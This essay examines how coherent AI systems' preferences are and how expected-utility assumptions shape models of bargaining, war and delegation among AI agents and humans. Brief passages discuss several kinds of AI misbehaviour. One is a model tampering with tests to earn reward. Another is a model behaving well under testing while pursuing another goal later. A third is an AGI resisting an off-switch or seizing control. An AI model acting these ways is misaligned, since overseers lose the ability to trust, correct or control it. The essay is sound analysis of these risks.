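Greedier bargainers can survive too. In a simplified example with invented numbers, pairs of bargainers divide $100. Stubborn ones demand $60, and rational ones recognise them and settle for $40. (In Abreu and Sethi's model, rational bargainers can't tell who is stubborn, and may pretend to be stubborn.) Two rational bargainers take $50 each, two stubborn ones get nothing, and being rational costs $1. If 22% of the population is stubborn, a stubborn bargainer averages 0.78 × $60 = $46.80, and a rational one averages the same amount, 0.22 × $40 + 0.78 × $50 − $1. Below 22%, stubborn bargainers earn more than rational ones and become more common, while above 22% they earn less and become rarer. Competition therefore keeps both kinds in existence, and the whole $100 is wasted in the roughly 5% of meetings where both bargainers are stubborn.

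A stubborn bargainer can satisfy every axiom. If it has a utility of 1 for getting at least $60 and 0 for anything less, holding out maximizes its expected utility. So Abreu and Sethi's result doesn't show that incoherent agents survive competition, but it does undermine the expectation that competition will leave only flexible agents that take the best deal available. Analysts who model bargaining between AI systems often rely on that expectation as well as on the axioms.

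## How coherent the preferences and actions of current AI systems are

Theory doesn't settle how closely advanced AI will approximate expected utility maximization, but researchers can test existing systems. They have mostly tested language models, and two of the best-known results seem to conflict. In one, the choices of larger models fit a utility function better, while in the other, models' mistakes become less consistent the longer they work on a problem.

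### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that a model chooses one outcome over the other.

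They then assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the averages and variances from some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles among randomly chosen triples of outcomes. The rate was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin toss.

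Expected utility maximization requires a consistent ranking of outcomes and also restricts preferences over lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues therefore included lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the probability-weighted utility of its outcomes. This is some evidence for independence, but a model with a small average gap could still violate independence in choices like Allais's, which depend on a 1% chance.

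The fitted utilities also predicted some answers outside the A-or-B format. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) found a similar trend when models had to start work on whatever they chose. The researchers offered 20 models choices between questions to answer, between professional tasks, and between shorter and longer versions of the same task. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. For example, they chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position in the question, so the researchers had to correct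 for this when measuring preference strength.

### Small improvements and forced answers

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set in a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. The researchers produced seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed if its probability of choosing an outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

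The 16 tested set-ups passed 59.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning (text in which a model works through a problem before answering) did best, at 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so they could usually tell which version was better.

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

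| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but it lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate is a rough measure that can understate or overstate how well a model's choices track the improvements. A single dip, however small, fails the whole series. This may explain the lowest score, 10.1%, from a model that had completed only its first stage of training. The researchers read that model's probabilities directly, so even minute dips counted, although its choices closely followed the order of the versions overall. A model that ignores the improvements altogether, however, passes because a flat line never dips. Ajayi and colleagues report that Opus 4.6's line was notably flat, so its high score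 may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

Some of the failures may come from incomplete preferences instead of incoherent ones. A model with a preferential gap between two outcomes prefers neither, even after one of them improves slightly. It may then answer "A" or "B" arbitrarily, and the results will look like a cycle. With reasoning on, models passed 39% of the time on outcomes about personal freedom and 43% on religion, against 89% on life and species. We would expect this pattern if models had more gaps where values are hard to compare. It also fits the researchers' suggestion that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text.

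A forced choice cannot distinguish these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with a preferential gap can also be decisive when forced to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models may also answer "equal" or "depends", though it leaves those answers out when constructing rankings. To identify a preferential gap, a researcher would also have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model still declined to choose.

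### Rankings that appear only on average

*Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models, without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model judged violations of seven moral principles in 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's majority choices on all 21 pairs. Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking in only about one in 400 sets. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 of the 60 sets.

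The rankings were also unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or changed which choices violated it, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had consistent, nearly identical rankings. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

An example with invented numbers shows how averaging can create a ranking. The table gives the probability that a model chooses the first of two options.

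| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the original order, the model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. In the reversed order, its usual choices form the opposite cycle. The averages across the two orders still fit a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

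*Utility Engineering* also averaged over the order of the options, which could partly explain its low rate of cycles. Averaging is reasonable for testing whether any preference remains once the effect of order is removed. But an AI system negotiating a contract will see the options in one particular order, and its average over both orders may not predict its behavior well.

Cycles can also arise from sources other than order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with published weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it chose the old woman over the athlete. The researchers rejected the hypothesis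 that the models' choices came from one ranking plus random noise, even when they held the wording and order fixed.

This conclusion needs a small qualification because their test assumes equal noise for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. A single ranking with unequal noise could explain some of the irregularities, but not a cycle in a model's majority choices, like the one with the athlete.

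Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one at a time. Such a model could produce cycles in the same way as the three-person board. If it is equally likely to use the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one did, though one was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. Some models also needed several rankings to fit their answers about which of two cities has more people. That question has a right answer, so the extra rankings can't all represent competing values.

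Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that cycles are unavoidable in systems that work by predicting the next word. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to "yes" when asked whether A is true, 40% when asked about B, and 80% when asked about "A or B". If it always gives the most likely answer, it will deny both A and B but affirm "A or B". Goldstein argues that choices between actions have the same problem, because picking the most likely description of a choice is different from picking the choice with the highest expected value.

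His argument assumes that the model's probabilities consistently reflect what sentences mean and that the model is uncertain about which actions are preferable. The argument also applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to, so it can stay consistent with them. This would protect an AI agent from exploitation during a single long negotiation, but not from a trader who can start a new conversation for every offer.

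### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

We may not be able to predict how hard a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highly from its answers, even if they are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

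Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries for an outcome it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after an instruction to make a special effort won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor did affect the entries when it was going to fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. However, the researchers picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than a result of weighing outcomes.

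Taken with Wang and colleagues' results, this suggests that preferences can predict which task a model picks without predicting how well it does the task. So it would be risky to use a utility function from a questionnaire to predict how hard an AI agent will bargain.

### Errors that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

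error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100, and one model answers 70 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average answer is 90, so its squared bias is 100. Its variance is 400, so its total error, the sum of the two, is 500. A second model answers 97 or 101 equally often, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 4 and its total error is 5. Variance makes up 80% of the total error in both cases, so both models have an error-incoherence of 80%, even though the first model's error is a hundred times larger.

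Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included repairing real software, answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and answering questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests the repaired program passed.

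Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had noticeably higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though both groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but tended to be higher on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers infer that the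 models learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence. In tests on o4-mini, averaging a group of answers divided the variance by the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging four of the first model's answers would cut its variance from 400 to 100 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Averaging 16 would cut error-incoherence to 20%. But this often won't work for an agent acting in the world, because it can't average the results of actions such as sending emails.

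### What error-incoherence says about danger

Hägele and colleagues suggest that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for misspecified training objectives, where developers reward something other than what they want. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate if the other errors shrank. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with them, and better training on the same objective would make it tamper more reliably.

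Critics objected that the ratio is a poor measure of danger because it ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 100%, but it wouldn't necessarily be harmless if it were very powerful. One of the researchers replied that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because whatever unintended goal it pursued would change between copies and over time. That would help if the errors on the test resembled the dangerous ones. But a model that behaved well during testing so that it could pursue another goal later would show hardly any bias until it was too late to prevent the harm.

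The ratio can also be high because a model is usually right. If a repaired program passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The total is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by that total, is p. A model that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, while one that always fails has an error-incoherence of zero. Because a task can be so hard that a model fails it the same way every time, it is not trivial that harder tasks produce more variable errors, contrary to what another critic thought.

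Another problem is that some good behaviour is random. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each move with equal probability. An analyst who scored every move against one "correct" answer would find a lot of variance in a perfect player. This matters for conflict between AI systems, where being predictable can put a system at a disadvantage.

Comparing attempts at the same question does not fully separate reasoning length from difficulty either. One critic pointed out that a short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make several look plausible. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes models less consistent.

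Another criticism is that error-incoherence groups together failures with different causes. An agent might forget an instruction it received hours earlier, never look up a fact it needed, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly because of its values. Better memory would fix the forgetting but not the bad choices that come from the agent's values. To separate the causes, the critic proposed repeating the forgotten information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more, and seeing which failures remained. He expected forgetting to explain most of the variance on long tasks, but offered no experimental evidence.

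The smaller models in the bowl experiment illustrate a similar problem with bias. Their errors were more consistent because they were worse at imitating the algorithm, not because they were aiming for a different point. Bias can therefore come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal.

Still, the results are weak evidence against the common fear that AI systems will become very good at pursuing goals before they acquire the right ones. Such a system would tend to make consistent mistakes, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. The models in these experiments made consistent mistakes less often than one would expect if the fear were correct, at least on tasks where the developers' intentions were clear.

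### How both findings can be true

The two lines of research measure different things. *Utility Engineering* has models answer with a single letter and averages over many answers, which removes much of the variation between attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures that variation, often after many steps, where early mistakes can affect all the later ones.

An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still fail at long tasks. If it carries out each step correctly 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. If its mistakes send it in different directions, its failures on the longer task will be mostly variance, even though its preferences contain no cycles.

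A model with cyclic preferences could reliably complete a long programming task if the task never required it to compare the outcomes in the cycle. So success at long tasks is not evidence that an agent's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms.

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* are also fairly old. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, whereas the later preference tests include 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Since then, agents have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete 214-minute tasks half the time, though a later correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated that the equivalent task length for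 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

This growth shows that agents now make fewer fatal mistakes per hour of work, or recover from more of them. Some critics also take it as evidence that AI systems are becoming more coherent, since an agent has to keep pursuing the same goal to finish a long task. But developers are trying to reduce total error, which could shrink and still consist mostly of variance.

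## Where expected utility enters scenarios with many agents and many principals

Researchers usually use models from economics and political science to forecast how AI systems will treat each other. Most of these models use expected utility only at certain steps, and some of the conclusions hardly depend on it.

### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since both sides would do better to agree to the war's likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. He set aside wars started by irrational leaders and wars that harm people other than the leaders who start them, and he treated each state as a single agent.

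In his model, A and B divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. For two risk-neutral sides, the values of fighting are:

A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

B: 1 − p − c_B

Both sides prefer a settlement to fighting if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This is the bargaining range.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the damage to the two sides. Because the damage is measured relative to the prize's value, two sides that care little about the prize have a wide range even if a war would do little damage in absolute terms.

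The model uses expected utility when it assigns a war a single value. A 60% chance of the prize counts for exactly 0.6 of the prize, which requires the independence axiom. The model also assumes completeness, which gives each side a definite lowest share it would accept. An agent with a preferential gap between fighting and some possible shares has no such cutoff.

The axioms alone don't guarantee a bargaining range. Fearon also assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side is risk-seeking. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and thinks such leaders are rare, though Hitler may have been one. But a risk-seeking agent can satisfy every axiom and still prefer war to any division its opponent would accept.

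The argument for one peaceful option needs much weaker assumptions. Instead of fighting, the two sides could hold a lottery that A wins 60% of the time. This has the same odds as the war without the costs, so both should prefer it even if they violate independence, provided they agree on the odds and dislike the costs. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, apparently to avoid wars. However, it is difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

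### Why maximizers might still fight

Fearon's main explanations for war are that states have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, and that they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Clifton's post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, extends this list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. The post defines an outcome as costly conflict if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer, and gives four causes: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, and conflict-prone preferences. Fearon's numbers can illustrate each cause.

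Suppose A doesn't know how much utility B would lose by fighting. The loss might be 0.1, as before, or 0.3, in which case B would let A take up to 0.9. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in if its loss would be 0.3, but otherwise they fight, which is worth only 0.5 to A. The larger demand has the higher expected utility if A thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B's loss would be 0.3. At 60%, for example, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so A accepts a 40% chance of war.

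B can't avoid this by saying that it is willing to fight, because it would say so whether or not it was true. It would have to prove its willingness. Clifton suggests that AGIs might do this by letting others inspect copies of them. If proof is easy to provide, the most determined agents have a reason to provide it, then the next most determined, and so on, until others take silence as a sign of weakness. But an agent may refuse if the inspection would also reveal a vulnerability.

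Inability to commit can cause a war even when the only uncertainty is about who would win. Suppose there is a new prize worth 1 each year for four years, and the winner of a war keeps all the remaining prizes. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.9 from next year. If B attacks now, it expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5, where the 0.1 subtracted is its loss from fighting. If B waits, A can limit B's share of the later prizes to what B would expect from a later war, which is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Even if A gave up all of this year's prize, B would get only 1.2, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a treaty that gave B 0.4 a year, but A would want to break it as soon as it became stronger. This argument relies on backward induction and stable preferences as well as on expected utility. If B looked only one year ahead, it would accept this year's settlement and be worse off later.

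Miscoordination can occur when agents commit to demands without knowing what the other will do. Suppose A can insist on 0.65 or be flexible, and B can insist that A take only 0.55 or be flexible. If only one insists, it gets its way. If neither does, A gets 0.6, and if both do, they fight and A gets 0.5. Insisting has higher expected utility for each side if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to insist. So if each thinks the other is 40% likely to insist, both insist and they fight, although both demands were inside the bargaining range. Being better at making commitments wouldn't help, and could make things worse. However, an agent that judged each option by its worst case, like the one that can explain Ellsberg's urn, would be flexible, because A's worst case is 0.55 if it is flexible and 0.5 if it insists.

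Finally, an agent might have preferences that make fighting more attractive, such as spite or a taste for risk. If each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, only 0.6 remains, and both sides are indifferent between that settlement and fighting. These agents can satisfy all the axioms, so making an AI system more coherent would not remove the danger. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewarded agents for doing better than their opponents.

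### What the list leaves out

Clifton claims that the list is exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases, and supports this with an informal argument. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that agents can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium if they can make conditional commitments and randomize together, and if the outcome gives each agent more than it could secure alone. (An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.) So if agents know each other's preferences and every equilibrium is inefficient, they must lack one of these abilities. If they don't know each other's preferences, private information can also cause the inefficiency. Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, agents may fail to reach it, because they can maximize expected utility without predicting each other correctly.

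In one edge case, both agents correctly expect each other to play an inefficient equilibrium, so neither has a reason to change. In another, an agent refuses to cooperate because it thinks its opponent might punish cooperators.

The claim covers only rational agents, which Clifton defines as expected utility maximizers. An equilibrium consists of best responses, which an agent with cyclic preferences may not have. Randomising together also helps only if the agents value the mixture highly enough, which they might not if they violate independence. The list therefore omits agents that fight because someone described a settlement as a loss, because their preferences suddenly changed, or because they made an arithmetic mistake.

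Clifton's account treats limited reasoning mainly as an obstacle to disclosure and commitment. For example, an AGI may be too complicated for others to verify how willing it is to fight, or early AGIs may be able to start a war before they can foresee and prevent one. The account doesn't cover what such agents would do if they also chose badly among their options. Still, the four causes remain when agents are incoherent, since an agent with preferential gaps can be just as unable to keep a treaty as one without them.

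### Delegation games

In many scenarios, each AI agent acts for a principal whose preferences may differ from its own. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) models this by having each principal hand over all decisions to its own agent. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a utility of 6 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's utility by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront.

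| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they could commit to a coin toss for the autobahn, each would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. But the toss's advantage depends on the independence axiom. An agent that squares its probabilities, like the one that made Allais's choices, would value the toss at 2 + 4 × 0.5² = 3, the same as the traffic jam, so two such cars would have no reason to agree to it.

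The passengers may have other preferences. One might want the scenic route, for example, but ride in a car that cares only about speed. The car may also be bad at choosing routes. Sourbut and colleagues separate these problems with four measures:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best response |
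| Collective | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other's | How well the agents overcome their differences to reach a high total utility |

An agent's individual capability is how well it does, given what the other agents do, on a scale from 0 for its worst available utility to 1 for its best. If the second car takes the beachfront, the first car can get a utility anywhere from 0 to 6. If the first car then takes the autobahn 80% of the time, it averages 4.8, so its capability is 0.8.

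The measure doesn't depend on why an agent falls short, so it already allows for a good deal of bounded rationality and for the mistakes real agents make. The car might choose at random one time in five, or settle for a route that is good enough. But the theory measures those mistakes against a utility function, so it requires complete and consistent preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences or preferential gaps has no single scale from worst to best on which to measure its mistakes.

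Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how far the principals' average utility can fall below its maximum, given the agents' alignment and capabilities. They also show that for any shortfall in individual capability, however small, there is a game in which perfectly capable agents would all get their favourite outcome, but agents with that shortfall can end up close to the worst one. Many games are less fragile. In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordination is easy in such small games.

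Even if all the agents are perfectly capable and each shares its principal's preferences, the principals may not reach their highest average utility. They will reach an efficient outcome, but the agents may give some principals' interests more weight than others'. This result assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's, which is a separate question from whether each person has a utility function.

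### Failures that hardly need utilities

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cover a wider range of failures and rely less on expected utility. They distinguish three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals reach an inefficient outcome. This includes wars, but also overfishing and lawsuits.
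- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete, such as by keeping prices high.

Clifton uses "miscoordination" differently, to include agents with different goals whose demands turn out to be incompatible.

Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions to show that agents can fail to coordinate even without a conflict of interest. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. In 40 simulated scenes, the two models failed to clear a path 77.5% of the time, compared with 5% for models without this training. The experiment is small and the models are old, but we can explain the result without a utility function. Each model followed a sensible rule that was incompatible with the other's.

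The three categories assume that agents have goals one can compare. It isn't clear how to classify two chatbots whose choices depend on the order of the options. Calling an outcome inefficient also requires the agents to prefer some alternative, but they don't need utilities over lotteries or even complete preferences.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that contribute to these failures, including private information, difficulty making commitments, and errors that spread through a network of agents. They describe the factors as largely independent of the agents' exact incentives, and some can cause harm through incompetence alone. If one agent misreads a number and a hundred others rely on that reading, they can all make mistakes whether or not any of them has coherent preferences.

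The assumption matters more for predicting which failures will become rarer. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other. But they think conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that differ from what people want for the group. This argument requires agents to pursue their goals fairly consistently, but not to satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

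### War between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AGIs that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally and calls this a worst case, because war could then happen even if nobody made a mistake.

In his version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting, nearly the same range as before. He gives three reasons why humans and AGIs might still fight.

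First, they may disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there would be no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. In Fearon's version, the bargaining range disappears if A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than their combined costs of war. For example, if the costs are 0.1 each, and A puts its chance at 0.6 while B puts it at 0.35, A would want at least 0.5 and B would offer no more than 0.45.

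Fearon argues that rational leaders should be able to disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't. Some of Goldstein's examples don't fit this argument. He expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so to overestimate their own chance of winning. This overconfidence can cause a war even if neither side maximizes expected utility.

His second reason is that AI systems are likely to become more powerful, which gives humans a reason to attack early, like B in the four-year example. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power. An AGI that accepted an off-switch, for instance, would be weaker in every later negotiation. This argument depends heavily on both sides looking ahead.

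The third is that humans and AGIs may have trouble limiting a war. Human enemies can often agree without words to spare each other's cities, but AGIs may have no cities. Goldstein uses these payoffs:

| | Other side fights total war | Other side fights limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Fight limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

An expected utility maximizer will limit the war if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. An agent that considers only the worst case will always choose total war, because its worst payoff is then 0.1 instead of 0. But considering only the worst case led to a compromise when A and B were deciding whether to insist on their demands. So departing from expected utility can make conflict more or less likely, depending on the game.

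Goldstein thinks his analysis applies to a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents, or a government of different ones, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. This is plausible for power shifts, which could threaten almost any agent that can look ahead. It is less convincing for the payoffs above. A group of AGIs that voted by majority could have cyclic preferences, as the three-person board did, and no single column of payoffs could represent those. He also mentions causes of war that his model leaves out, such as fear, hasty mistakes, and leaders who want a scapegoat.

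A more recent paper, Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), depends almost completely on this assumption. It compares an AGI's expected reward from seizing control with its expected reward from remaining under human control. Saklakov argues that if seizing control is at least as good, no stable peace is possible, because humans will foresee the danger and try to shut the AGI down first. His theorem assumes that both sides maximize expected utility and know each other's incentives. It does not apply to an AGI with a preferential gap between the two options, because the difference in expected reward is then undefined. Saklakov conjectures that with several AGIs, one willing to seize power could destabilize the peace, but he leaves the proof to future work.

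The table below lists what each scenario takes from expected utility theory, along with other idealizations that do some of the work.

| Scenario | Axiom or idealization used | What could change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining range (Fearon) | Completeness, independence, agreed odds, no taste for risk | The range could widen, shrink or vanish, or have no definite edges |
| War from private information (Clifton) | Independence, and a single probability for each type of opponent | The agent could demand more or less, so the risk of war could rise or fall |
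| Attack before a power shift (Clifton, Goldstein) | Backward induction and stable preferences | A short-sighted agent might not attack, and an unstable one might break a treaty it had meant to keep |
| Incompatible demands (Clifton) | A single probability that the other side will insist | Agents that consider only the worst case would compromise |
| Spite (Clifton) | Stable preferences about the other side's losses | Little, since spiteful agents need not be maximizers |
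| Two self-driving cars (Sourbut and colleagues) | A utility function for each agent and principal, but not perfect choice | Capability would be undefined for agents with gaps or cycles, and a coin toss might no longer help |
| Clashing driving conventions (Hammond and colleagues) | A shared goal | Almost nothing, because the failure comes from incompatible rules |
| Failure to limit a war (Goldstein) | A single probability that the other side will show restraint | Agents that consider only the worst case would always choose total war |
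| AGI seizing control (Saklakov) | Completeness, independence, and knowledge of each other's incentives | The theorem would make no prediction for an AGI with a gap between the two options |

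## Agents that act for several principals

An AI agent can violate the expected utility axioms even if everyone it works for satisfies them. In the delegation games described above, each principal had its own agent. An agent shared by several principals must combine their preferences, and the obvious ways to do this either violate an axiom or require someone to decide how much weight each principal's preferences get.

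Suppose a brewery, a bakery and a dairy share an AI agent that will rent one warehouse for all three. The table gives each firm's utility for three sites.

| | Antwerp | Bremen | Calais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Bakery | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Dairy | 4 | 1 | 10 |

### Going by majority

If the agent follows the majority, it prefers Antwerp to Bremen (as the brewery and the dairy do), Bremen to Calais (as the brewery and the bakery do) and Calais to Antwerp (as the bakery and the dairy do). These preferences form a cycle like the three-person board's, which violates transitivity.

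A cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the outcome. Someone who wants Antwerp can have the agent compare Bremen with Calais first, then compare the winner, Bremen, with Antwerp. Starting with Calais against Antwerp leads to Bremen, and starting with Antwerp against Bremen leads to Calais.

The order can lead the agent to an option that is worse for every firm than the one it started with. Suppose a broker offers the Bremen site for a fee that lowers each firm's utility by 1 unit. An agent that holds Bremen without the fee would swap it for Antwerp, Antwerp for Calais, and Calais for Bremen with the fee, each time with a majority in favour. This is a money pump, though it wouldn't work on any of the three firms alone.

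McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such cycles are normal when options differ in several ways, such as price, size and location. A series of majority votes can then usually lead from almost any option to almost any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, point out that this result assumes sincere voting, in which people support whichever option they prefer at each step without looking ahead. They also argue that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre of the range of options.

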